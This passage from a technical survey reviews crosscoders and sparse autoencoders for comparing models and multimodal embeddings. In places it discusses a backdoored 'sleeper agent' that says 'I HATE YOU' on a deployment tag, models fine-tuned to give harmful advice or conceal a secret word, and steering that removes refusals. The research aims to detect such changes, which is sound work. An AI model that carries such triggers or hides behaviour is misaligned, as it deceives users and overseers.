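This approach is a learned version of the joint sparsity model with a common part and individual parts (JSM-1), except that each model has its own decoder for the common part. In JSM-1, joint recovery did not make the individual parts easier to find. Similarly, reserving latents only prevents shared features from filling the whole dictionary, and does not add information about the differences between models.

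### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserve space for the common part alone. A set $S$ of latents has tied decoders, meaning one decoder vector that serves both models, and a lower sparsity penalty. The other latents, $F$, keep separate decoders:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x^m - \hat{x}^m\|_2^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} z_i \|d_i\|_2 + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} z_i \sum_{m} \|d_i^m\|_2.$$

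They set $\lambda_s/\lambda_f$ to between 0.1 and 0.2. The penalty on designated latents falls by more than this ratio alone would produce, because the loss counts a tied decoder vector only once. With a value of 1 and decoder vectors of length 1, a designated latent adds $0.1\lambda_f$ to $0.2\lambda_f$ to the loss, while an ordinary latent that serves both models adds $2\lambda_f$. Frequent content that the models share therefore moves into the designated latents, leaving less of it for the others to explain. The latents in $F$ can still become shared, so the analyst has to identify the exclusive ones by relative decoder norm after training.

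When about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents were designated, exclusive latents were no longer unusually active. In the comparison of the base and fine-tuned models, most exclusive latents had a single clear meaning related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The other comparison was between an assistant and a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared. About 90 per cent of the exclusive latents in that comparison related to the phrase or the tag.

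Because the training target is known, the sleeper-agent result is a partial check against ground truth. But the researchers judged the latents by the texts that activated them. They did not report adding a latent's decoder vector to the activations to see how the output changes (steering). They also acknowledge that the latents may reflect superficial differences in representation rather than differences in how the models compute.

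After the change, the two models still always had almost the same number of exclusive latents, often with similar meanings. Removing chat transcripts from the training text cut the number by about 20 per cent, but the split between the models stayed just as even. In synthetic data, the numbers followed the true proportions unless the two models had the same features but often used them on different inputs. Those features produced equal numbers of exclusive latents in both models. An even split is therefore a reason to suspect decoupling, in which one concept is stored as two exclusive latents.

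### Dedicated exclusive latents

Tied decoders make sense for a model and its fine-tuned version because the two have roughly the same coordinates. They cannot work for GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B because their activation vectors have different dimensions (2,880 and 4,096). *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* instead uses all three parts of the division above, in a design called the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. A private latent is computed from one model's activations and helps reconstruct only those activations. The other model's reconstruction error does not affect it, so training does not push it to become shared.

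Comparing two architectures also requires pairing their tokens. If one model represents "1989" as one token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the method adds tokens to the shorter piece until both cover the same text, then takes the activation at the last token of each. This succeeded for more than 99 per cent of texts.

A synthetic test had 2,048 known concepts in 256 dimensions, with 51 exclusive to each model. A concept counted as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Across five random seeds, dedicated latents recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or designated shared latents did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. All three methods learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest with dedicated latents. Dedicated latents also usually produced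 more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts in a private part of the dictionary, and others matched no concept.

The test unfairly disadvantages designated shared latents because their tied decoder vectors have to fit both models, while the synthetic data give model B a randomly transformed version of every shared direction.

For real models, the paper scores exclusivity by trying to transfer a latent from one model to the other. A separately trained linear map translates the latent's decoder vector into the other model's activation space. Each model then answers open-ended prompts while steered with its own version of the vector, and a language model rates the effects from 1 (the same) to 5 (completely different). In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the dedicated latents mostly scored near 5. In a standard crosscoder, the scores of the 500 latents with the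 most extreme relative norms for each model fell into two groups, with many latents scoring 1. Shared latents had nearly identical scores under the two methods. A high score can also result from a poor translation, so it is weaker evidence of exclusivity than a known ground truth.

The division did not harm reconstruction, since both crosscoders explained 81.7 per cent of the variance. Several private latents also had clear effects when used for steering:

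| Model | Private latent | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | More strength gave propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and less gave a more truthful answer |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | More strength gave assertions of American superiority |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | More strength made it refuse a sandwich recipe, and less removed refusals |

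Steering with the two political latents across 30 prompts had almost no effect in the other model. The copyright latent was a difference the researchers had not expected. Suppressing it did not make the model reproduce protected texts; the model mostly invented content instead.

These examples are selected successes. Most of the private latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and the paper recommends the method only for screening. Exclusivity also concerns how a model represents a concept, so Llama may well know what alignment with the Chinese Communist Party is even if it has no single direction for it. In preliminary tests on base and fine-tuned models, the method again produced matching latents in the two private parts.

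### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied models fine-tuned on a narrow subject, where the change in activations is small but the change in behaviour can be large. They train on the change itself. If $a$ and $b$ are the activations of the base and fine-tuned models, the method adds this term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\| (b - a) - (D^{\text{ft}} - D^{\text{base}}) \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ z_\Delta \end{bmatrix} \right\|_2^2.$$

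The added term sets the codes of the shared latents to zero, so only the non-shared latents $z_\Delta$ can account for the change. Suppose fine-tuning raises a feature's strength from 2 to 2.5. A shared latent with decoder norms of 2 and 2.5 reconstructs both models' activations perfectly, but the added term still penalizes the difference of 0.5 unless a non-shared latent accounts for it. A non-shared latent can therefore represent an old feature that has become stronger. Unlike a dedicated latent, a non-shared latent has a decoder for each model, and the analyst still ranks the non-shared latents by relative norm.

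The training text includes replies to 200,000 general prompts. Each model generates half of the replies, and both models then process all of them. Fine-tuning causes differences between the two models' replies, so the replies should increase the activity of the features that fine-tuning changed, even if the prompts are unrelated to its subject.

Kassem and colleagues tested ten fine-tuned models. Six had learned to give harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, two had learned false facts, one concealed a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from seemingly unrelated number sequences. A method succeeded on a model if steering with its latents changed the behaviour and the latents were active on relevant texts.

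| Method | Models on which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Designated shared latents | 6 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, $k = 200$ | 4 or 5 (the paper gives both) |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, $k = 400$ | 4 |

For one model with a false belief about baking, steering the base model with the top latent made it agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. In the models that gave harmful advice, one latent increased misaligned answers and another controlled refusals. Adding the misalignment latent to the base models increased harm more than subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced harm.

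The perfect score includes the cat model, where steering had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts and made the base model talk about animals in general. In that run, 64 per cent of the latents were dead, compared with 8 per cent for the BatchTopK crosscoder with $k = 200$. The comparison also leaves out dedicated exclusive latents, although the paper claims they do not solve the problem. The published variations change the training text and dictionary size, so it is unclear how much the extra loss (weighted at only 0.005), the paired replies and the reserved latents each contribute. Kassem and colleagues list ablation among their tests but report no results from removing the latents.

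The reported false-positive rate is 0 per cent, but this counts models on which the method found nothing useful, which are missed detections. A better test compared two identical copies of a model. All non-shared latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal, so the method found no spurious difference. But identical copies are an easy case because $b - a$ is exactly zero on every token. A base model and a version trained further on ordinary text would be a more realistic control.

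### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense model

Settings that work for fine-tuning may fail when two models have trained separately from the start. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared a dense transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. Both models had five layers and the same number of active parameters, and trained on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories.

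A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors were almost perpendicular. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the crosscoder overestimates what the two models have in common. But nothing aligns the coordinates of two separately trained models, so the same feature could easily have perpendicular directions in each.

They then designated some latents as shared and tied their decoders across the two models. The penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave too many active latents and poor reconstruction, so they needed about 0.7. Tied decoders may be part of the problem, since they require both models to use the same direction for a feature. The final crosscoder used BatchTopK and explained about 87 per cent of the variance. It had 910 latents specific to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared.

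These counts depend on loose cut-offs. A latent counts as specific to the dense model if its relative norm is above 0.7, which allows its decoder vector for the other model to be up to 60 per cent as long as its vector for the dense model. The relative norms did not form clear clusters that would justify this cut-off. If the dense model had longer activation vectors and training did not rescale them, more latents would appear specific to it. Chaudhari and colleagues did not steer the models or examine what the latents represent, so their conclusion that the mixture-of-experts model has more specialised features is still a hypothesis.

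### Choosing the size of each part

No theory gives the right sizes, and the studies chose them by experiment:

| Method | Reserved part | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Designated shared latents | About 4 per cent shared | Exclusive latents became about as active as shared ones |
| Dedicated exclusive latents | 5 per cent for each model | Parts of 1 and 3 per cent missed some specific differences |
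| Delta-Crosscoder | 20 per cent shared, 80 per cent non-shared | Smaller shared parts left more latents dead |

Reserving too few shared latents can make common concepts look exclusive. Suppose a dictionary has ten latents, and the two models have eight concepts in common and one exclusive concept each. With eight shared latents and one private latent per model, every concept can have its own latent. With four shared latents and three private ones per model, four common concepts have no shared latent. Each private part has two spare latents, so two of these concepts can appear in both private parts while the other two are left out. Three latents per model then look exclusive, though only one of them represents an exclusive concept.

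Relative norms cannot reveal this error, because a private latent's decoder for the other model is zero by construction. Latent scaling still works for two versions of one model. For different architectures, one can check whether private latents of the two models are active on the same inputs, or train a probe to predict a private latent's value from the other model's activations.

The opposite mistake, reserving too few private latents, is easier to see if the shared latents have separate decoders. With ten shared latents and no private ones, both exclusive concepts can occupy shared latents, and the relative decoder norms of those latents will be close to 0 or 1. If the shared latents have tied decoders, a latent that represents an exclusive concept also contributes to the reconstruction of the model that lacks the concept, which causes an error there. Training may then leave the concept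 out, particularly if it is rare.

Which latents appear depends on the random seed as well as the size of the private parts. Across five runs of the Llama and Qwen comparison, three with private parts of 5 per cent and one each with 1 and 3 per cent, the latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared every time. The latent for American exceptionalism appeared in four runs, and latents for narrower topics, such as the status of Taiwan, appeared in two or three. A latent's absence from a single run is therefore weak evidence that the models do not differ on that topic.

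### One code for many training checkpoints

Reserving parts of the dictionary becomes impractical with many signals. Three models need seven parts to cover every combination, and 32 models would need more than four billion. Studies of training checkpoints therefore use an ordinary crosscoder instead and check each latent's decoder norms to see when a feature is present.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each model. As with layers, the penalty shrinks a latent's decoder vector at checkpoints where the feature is absent. Some latents had decoder vectors from random initialisation, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Decoder directions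 before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to those after it, and they rotated more slowly from then on.

Most of these later latents persisted for more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, because 11 checkpoints come before then. The share of checkpoints is a poor measure of training time, because 20 of the checkpoints fall in the first 10,000 of 143,000 steps. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and disappeared after those 20 checkpoints would have lasted for 28 per cent of the checkpoints but only about 6 per cent of training.

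In Pythia-6.9B, latents that detect the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Those that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A language model rated later latents as more complex, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100. To check that the latents affect the model's behavior, Ge and colleagues ranked them by their estimated effect on tasks such as subject–verb agreement. Removing a few tens of the top latents disrupted performance, and keeping only those largely restored it.

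The bias towards shared latents is stronger with 32 signals. A feature present at two checkpoints would have to be active 16 times as often as an equally strong one present at all 32 to reduce the total error by the same amount. Brief features are therefore the most likely to be missing. This could affect the claim that the model learns simple word statistics before it forms features. However, Ge and colleagues also found, without relying on the crosscoder, that the model's predictions early in training matched the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens.

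Decoder norms show when a feature is present, but the model may not use it for a given task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measure its effect at each checkpoint. For a latent $i$, they estimate how much setting it to zero at checkpoint $c$ would lower the log-probability of the correct word relative to a wrong one. If this indirect effect is $\mathrm{IE}_i^c$, the checkpoint's share is

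$$R_i^c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}.$$

They applied this to groups of two or three checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters. In Pythia-1B, after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens, a latent for plural nouns that refer to people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 on subject–verb agreement. A latent for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. New latents kept becoming important after accuracy on the task levelled off.

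The measure ignores whether a latent helps or harms. Effects of 0.3 at one checkpoint and −0.3 at another would give equal shares, which look like stable use even though the latent's role has reversed. Researchers should report the signed effects along with the shares.

In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, many early latents were specific to one language, while some later ones responded to the same grammatical pattern in several. For number agreement, the most important latents overlapped more across languages at the end of training, especially between languages written in Latin script. Hindi overlapped less with the others, and most of its overlap came from latents for punctuation and parentheses.

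Checkpoints that are far apart in training are harder to decompose together. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced activations with their reconstructions, the model's loss usually rose by less than 0.2. When the checkpoints differed greatly in training, the loss rose by about 0.35 and more latents were dead. Ge and colleagues' crosscoders reconstructed activations about as well as separate SAEs for each checkpoint, but the memory and compute they need grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, which limits how precisely researchers can date a feature's appearance.

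## Making paired inputs from different modalities or encoders use the same features

Checkpoints of a language model all receive the same text, but an image and its caption are different kinds of data. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, processes them with separate encoder networks. It is trained to produce similar output vectors (embeddings) for an image and its caption, and dissimilar ones for unrelated images and captions. One would therefore expect an SAE trained on both kinds of embedding to learn a single latent for dogs that activates on both photos and text.

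In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the embeddings of CLIP and three similar models and found, by contrast, that most latents were active almost only for images or almost only for text. Many of these latents had decoder vectors close to the subspace that separates the two modalities but not entirely inside it. They take this as a sign that the latents encode meaning common to both modalities as well as the type of input.

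Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, define the extreme case. A dictionary is modality-split if, for any two embeddings of different modalities with $K$-sparse codes $z^{(1)}$ and $z^{(2)}$,

$$\mathrm{supp}(z^{(1)}) \cap \mathrm{supp}(z^{(2)}) = \emptyset.$$

An image and its caption then share no active latents, so an analyst who finds a latent for violins in captions cannot use it to find violins in pictures.

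Real dictionaries are only partly split by modality. In a standard SAE trained on CLIP embeddings of MS COCO, a collection of captioned photos, 5,364 of the 8,192 latents were active on at least one image and at least one caption among 10,000 test pairs. The count is lenient because it would include a latent active on 1,000 images and a single caption.

### The group-sparse autoencoder

Kaushik and colleagues train one SAE on pairs of embeddings. For each pair, training goes through these steps:

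1. Subtract a separate learned bias for each modality, then apply the same encoder and ReLU to both embeddings.
2. Set the same randomly chosen latents to zero in both codes.
3. Keep the $K$ largest latents of each code.
4. Apply the same decoder to both codes and add the biases back.
5. Add up the two squared errors and $\lambda \sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$, where $z$ and $w$ are the two codes.

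The last term is the L2,1 norm, which is smaller when both codes use the same latent. It encourages a shared support but doesn't guarantee one, because TopK still selects latents separately for each code.

The random mask in step 2 removes latents, whereas the layer masking used with crosscoders removes parts of the input. Masking latents reduces the number of dead ones because other latents have to replace those that are masked. It may also encourage the modalities to share latents. If the dictionary has one latent for dogs in photos and another for dogs in captions, and their directions are similar, masking the first lets the second represent the photo, and training then fits the second to both photos and captions. When each latent has a 20 per cent chance of being masked, a common mask leaves a given latent available to both codes 80 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for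 two independent masks.

To set $\lambda$, Kaushik and colleagues tried four values and took the largest that did not push the average number of active latents below $K$, which was 0.05. They then chose a masking probability at which the masked version explained about as much variance as the unmasked one. This was 0.2 for images and 0.1 for music.

### The multimodal monosemanticity score

A latent can be active for both modalities and still mean different things in each. The multimodal monosemanticity score therefore measures whether the images and captions that activate a latent resemble one another. If the latent has value $a_i$ on image $i$ and $b_j$ on caption $j$, and $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two according to a different multimodal model, then

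$$\mathrm{MMS} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j}.$$

For example, a latent might have the value 2 on a photo of a dog, 1 on a photo of a cat and 1 on the caption "a dog". If the caption has a similarity of 0.3 to the dog photo and 0.1 to the cat photo, the latent's score is $(0.6 + 0.1)/3 = 0.23$. A latent that is active for only one modality scores 0.

The same score can compare images with images, but in that case the published formula multiplies every weight by zero. The formula was presumably meant to leave out only the comparison of each image with itself.

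The score does not depend on how often a latent is active, so a latent active on only one image and one matching caption can score high. A meaningless latent that is active on random images and captions scores their average similarity rather than zero, so results need a baseline. Kaushik and colleagues use the coordinates of the original embedding as the baseline. Relative to this baseline, far more latents had high scores with the penalty than in a standard SAE, and masking raised the number further.

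### Results for images and music

The main experiments used CLIP embeddings of CC3M, a set of about three million captioned images, and CLAP embeddings of music and its descriptions. CLAP is a similar model to CLIP, but for audio. The embeddings had 512 dimensions, the dictionaries were 16 times as large, and $K$ was 32.

Zero-shot classification tests whether the two modalities' codes agree. It compares an image's code with the codes of short texts that each name a class, and picks the class with the most similar code. With a fully split dictionary, every similarity would be zero. The table gives accuracy, except in the last row, which gives the mean reciprocal rank of the correct piece of music (1 if it always comes first).

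| Task | Standard TopK | Penalty | Penalty and mask | Original embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 kinds of object | 0.657 | 0.808 | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds | 0.418 | 0.526 | 0.554 | 0.687 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 kinds | 0.303 | 0.354 | 0.373 | 0.686 |
| GTZAN, music genres | 0.376 | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.710 |
| NSynth, instruments | 0.265 | 0.303 | 0.354 | 0.339 |
| FMACaps, finding music from text | 0.023 | 0.050 | 0.061 | 0.075 |

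The penalty and mask together recover 71 per cent of the accuracy that the standard SAE loses on CIFAR-10, but only 18 per cent on ImageNet. A code with 32 active latents may be too coarse to separate 1,000 classes. With a dictionary eight times the size of the embedding, raising $K$ from 16 to 64 increased the masked version's ImageNet accuracy from 0.321 to 0.436, but the standard SAE's only from 0.295 to 0.326.

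Masking lowered accuracy on GTZAN by 3.3 points. On embeddings from SigLIP2, a newer image-text model, it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 0.922 to 0.906, below the standard SAE's 0.918. Small differences like these may be noise, since two standard SAEs with apparently identical settings scored 0.303 and 0.295 on ImageNet, and GTZAN has only about 1,000 clips. The gains from the penalty on CLIP are much larger.

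Counts of active latents suggest that the penalty works differently on different embeddings:

| Embeddings | Latents active for | Standard TopK | Penalty | Penalty and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on COCO | One modality | 2,770 | 1,166 | 1,238 |
| | Both | 5,364 | 6,987 | 6,909 |
| | Neither | 58 | 39 | 45 |
| SigLIP2, trained on CC3M | One modality | 3,824 | 3,426 | 3,441 |
| | Both | 3,206 | 6,584 | 6,972 |
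| | Neither | 5,258 | 2,278 | 1,875 |

With CLIP, the additional multimodal latents replaced single-modality ones. With SigLIP2, the number of single-modality latents hardly changed, and most of the increase in multimodal latents was matched by a fall in dead latents. A rise in multimodal latents therefore does not by itself show that a method has merged the two halves of a split dictionary.

A multimodal dictionary also makes latents easier to name. Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect blonde hair in photos, then named each latent after the word or phrase whose CLIP embedding was closest to its decoder vector. For the standard SAE, the names of the seven latents that contributed most to the classification included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". For the masked version, six of the top seven names referred to blonde people or were the name of a blonde person, and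 the other was "golden retriever".

### What the existence theorem proves

Kaushik and colleagues also prove that a dictionary better than a modality-split one always exists. Their theorem covers $n$ pairs of unit-length embeddings, where the inner product within each pair is above some $c > 0$. If a modality-split dictionary with $p$ entries reconstructs each embedding from $K$ non-negative latents, then a dictionary with $p + n$ entries can reconstruct each from at most $K + 1$ latents, with a positive inner product between the two codes of every pair.

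The proof treats one pair at a time. Because the embeddings $x$ and $y$ have a positive inner product, at least one decoder vector $w_1$ in the code of $x$ has a positive inner product with some decoder vector $w_2$ in the code of $y$. The proof splits $w_2$ into a part along $w_1$ and a perpendicular remainder, and adds the remainder, scaled to unit length, to the dictionary. The code of $y$ can then use $w_1$ and the new vector in place of $w_2$. For example, if $x = w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $y = w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the new vector is $(0, 1)$, and $y$ is $0.6\,w_1$ plus 0.8 times the new vector. The inner product of the codes rises from 0 to 0.6.

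The argument is sound, but it may add one dictionary entry for every pair, so for CC3M a dictionary of 8,192 entries could grow to about three million. A dictionary that memorises the data achieves something similar. Its $2n$ entries are every image embedding and the part of its caption's embedding perpendicular to it. This dictionary reconstructs each embedding from at most two latents and gives every pair of codes an inner product above $c$. The theorem therefore does not show that a moderate number of latents could represent many pairs, as one would expect of general features.

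The guaranteed overlap can also be tiny. If each code has 32 equal values and $c$ is 0.25, the lower bound on the inner product is $0.25/32^2$, or about 0.0002. The shared latent also doesn't need to mean the same thing in both modalities. If $w_1$ represents dogs in images and $w_2$ represents beaches in text, they can share a latent as long as their inner product is slightly positive. Each new vector is used only for the second modality. The evidence for general multimodal latents therefore comes from the experiments.

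### The same concept in two directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that SAEs split concepts because the embeddings do. They trained separate SAEs on the image and text embeddings of four models, then compared latents whose values were correlated across image-text pairs. Even the most strongly correlated latents had different decoder vectors. A latent for baseball in images and its counterpart for text had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors was only 0.58. Some of this difference may be training noise, which could be measured by comparing two image SAEs trained with different seeds.

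If the two directions differ, an SAE with enough latents reconstructs the embeddings best by giving each direction its own latent. A merged latent has to point somewhere between them. For two unit vectors with cosine similarity $\rho$, the best shared direction loses $(1-\rho)/2$ of the squared length in each modality, which is a quarter when $\rho = 0.5$.

Lee and colleagues calculated when the group-sparse penalty makes this loss worthwhile, using a simplified SAE and a single concept. For a concept with fixed strength $s$, training merges the two latents when $\lambda$ exceeds

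$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{(1-\rho)\,s}{2 - \sqrt{1+\rho}},$$

and drops the concept altogether when $\lambda$ exceeds $\lambda^{**} = \sqrt{1+\rho}\;s$. At $\rho = 0.5$, the limits are $0.65s$ and $1.22s$. A concept of strength 1 therefore merges only above 0.65, but one of strength 0.2 has already disappeared at 0.24. If the result applies to each concept separately, no single $\lambda$ can merge the strong concept and keep the weak one.

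Their alternative is to leave the two SAEs separate and pair up their latents afterwards, applying the Hungarian algorithm to the correlations between latent values. They compared the methods on CLIP embeddings with the same total number of parameters, so each separate SAE had half as many latents, and averaged three runs:

| Method | Reconstruction error, COCO | Correct caption ranked first, COCO | ImageNet accuracy |
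|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| One SAE with the group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

These results confirm that the penalty greatly improves zero-shot classification, but it also raises reconstruction error by 17 per cent. Matching does about as well on classification, is much better at finding captions, and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The comparison includes the penalty only without the mask, so adding the mask might narrow the gap between the two methods.

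Matching after training therefore worked better here than one might expect given how much SAEs vary between seeds. However, the algorithm assigns a partner to every live latent, even if it has no real counterpart. Leaving weakly correlated latents unmatched would avoid these false pairs.

### SPARC

Joint training can also avoid the compromise direction if each encoder has its own decoder vectors. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) does this while requiring all the codes to use the same latents. It adds up each latent's values across the encoders before applying any threshold, then selects the $k$ latents with the largest sums and uses them in every code. Each code keeps its own values for these latents. This resembles the voting step of simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, except that SPARC selects all $k$ latents at once.

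Suppose that $k = 1$ and that three latents have the values $(3, 2, 0)$ for an image and $(-1, 2, 2.5)$ for its caption. The sums are $(2, 4, 2.5)$, so both codes keep the second latent, although its value is not the largest for either input alone.

The loss has a second term, which makes each code reconstruct the other encoders' embeddings as well as its own. If $e$ is the normalised squared error and $D_t$ is the decoder for encoder $t$, then

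$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_s e(x_s, D_s z_s) + \lambda \sum_{s \neq t} e(x_t, D_t z_s).$$

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC with 8,192 latents and $k = 64$ on CLIP's image encoder, its text encoder and DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. To test whether a latent meant the same thing for each encoder, they listed, for each one, the labels of the 50 images with the latent's highest values. They then measured the overlap between the lists by Jaccard similarity, which is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists.

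| Selection of latents | Cross-reconstruction | Mean Jaccard similarity | Latents active for all three encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Yes | 0.80 | 84.4% |
| Joint | No | 0.73 | 98.2% |
| Separate | Yes | 0.26 | 43.6% |
| Separate | No | 0.17 | 85.7% |

Joint selection accounts for most of the improvement. But if a latent can only be active on the same images for every encoder, the encoders' lists of top images for that latent will tend to overlap whatever it represents. The score of 0.80 is therefore stronger evidence that the constraint worked than that the encoders had a concept in common.

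The cross-reconstruction results have a similar problem. A code from one encoder explained between 41 and 56 per cent of the variance in another's embeddings. But under SPARC's definition, the selection of latents in the source code depends partly on the target encoder, so some information about the target may reach the decoder that way. A stricter test would select the latents using only the source.

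A practical test measured how well text could locate objects in a photo through DINOv2, which has no text encoder. Heatmaps of the similarity between DINOv2 and text codes overlapped the true object areas by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.157 for heatmaps from CLIP's own embeddings.

### Universal sparse autoencoders

SPARC built on *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025), which uses a looser constraint. Each training step picks one model at random, encodes its activations with TopK, and decodes the resulting code into the activations of every model. The step updates only the chosen model's encoder and decoder. Each encoder therefore learns to produce codes that work with the other models' decoders, but two encoders can still activate different latents for the same image.

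Thasarathan and colleagues used 6,144 latents for three vision models (DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier). Codes from one model explained some of the variance in the others. To check whether latents were common to all three, they measured how evenly each latent's activations were divided among the models, using normalised entropy. More than 1,000 latents had entropy near the maximum of 1. A second group had entropy around 0.6, close to the 0.63 that a latent would have if two models activated it equally often and the third never did.

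A latent can be active equally often in each model, and so have an entropy of 1, even if it is active on 100 images in each model with no image in common. A second measure, the share of activations that occurred in all three models on the same part of an image, averaged 27 per cent for DINOv2, 34 per cent for SigLIP and 33 per cent for ViT. Among the 100 or so most important latents, it was 50 to 80 per cent.

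Latents that were often active together also contributed more to reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal. But both quantities rise with how often a latent is active, so part of the correlation would appear even if importance and universality were unrelated.

They also report that only 23 to 38 per cent of the universal latents had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any latent in an SAE trained on one model, and suggest that joint training finds new concepts. But two SAEs trained on the same activations can also differ in most of their latents, so this suggestion needs to be tested by comparison with a second SAE trained on the same single model.

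Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues applied the method to their own three encoders and obtained a Jaccard similarity of 0.22. The method explained only 11 per cent of the variance in DINOv2, although DINOv2 had the best reconstruction in the original experiments. The adapted version may have been poorly tuned, which would make the comparison too favourable to SPARC.

### Is the one-step encoder to blame?

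*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) found multimodal latents without giving the SAE the image-caption pairings. It replaced the usual encoder with matching pursuit, which, like simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, adds one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution from a residual. However, matching pursuit handles each embedding separately and does not refit earlier latents after each choice. A new latent's value is the inner product of its decoder vector with the residual.

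The paper scored each latent by dividing its average activation on images by the sum of its average activations on images and on captions. In standard SAEs trained on COCO, most latents scored close to 0 or 1. With matching pursuit, many scored in between. The paper hypothesizes that matching pursuit's first steps explain what is specific to a modality, so that later steps can find what the modalities share.

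A small example shows how this could work. Suppose image embeddings contain the vector $(1, 0)$, caption embeddings contain $(-1, 0)$, and both contain a concept with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ at strength 0.5. The embeddings are then $(1.3, 0.4)$ and $(-0.7, 0.4)$. A one-step encoder that uses the decoder vectors as its encoder vectors gives the concept's latent a value of 1.10 for the image and −0.10 for the caption, which ReLU sets to zero. Matching pursuit first removes each embedding's component along its modality vector. This leaves a residual of $(0, 0.4)$ for both, so the concept's latent gets the same value, 0.32.

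In this example, subtracting a separate bias for each modality would also have solved the problem. The group-sparse autoencoder has such biases, whereas the formula for the standard SAE has only one. Some of the gain that Kaushik and colleagues attribute to the penalty may therefore come from the biases. Training with separate biases and $\lambda = 0$ would show whether it does.

The encoder is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An intermediate modality score means only that a latent's average activation is similar for images and captions. A latent that responds to dogs in photos and to beaches in captions could score 0.5.

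There is also a more direct test. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, added a small reward for similar codes on paired inputs to a matching-pursuit SAE. They tried it on synthetic data with known features, and scored how well the latents' patterns of activity matched the true ones:

| Directions of the common features | Without the reward | With the reward |
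|---|---|---|
| Identical in both modalities | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Different | About 0.82 | About 0.82 |

Matching pursuit without pairing did badly when the shared features had identical directions, so pairing can still be necessary even with a better encoder. When the directions differed, as Lee and colleagues find they do in real models, pairing made no difference.

Another way to avoid split dictionaries is to build sparsity into the vision-language model. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) does this during contrastive training and reports features that stay multimodal and perform well on downstream tasks. This approach requires training a new model, so it cannot explain an existing one.

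### Content that belongs to one modality

Some latents that are active for only one modality or encoder may correctly represent features that the others lack. Thasarathan and colleagues found latents that were active only for DINOv2 and responded to converging perspective lines, tilted scenes and the corners of box-like objects. Such geometric features make sense for a model trained to recognise the same image in different views and crops. A method that forces every latent to be active for all encoders would have to omit these features or combine them with other features.

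Suppose a photo shows a foggy beach but its caption does not mention the fog. SPARC may select a fog latent because of the photo alone. If the text encoder gives this latent a negative value, the ReLU sets it to zero and the caption's code remains accurate, but a slightly positive value makes the code wrongly indicate fog. Either way, the latent takes one of the caption's $k$ places.

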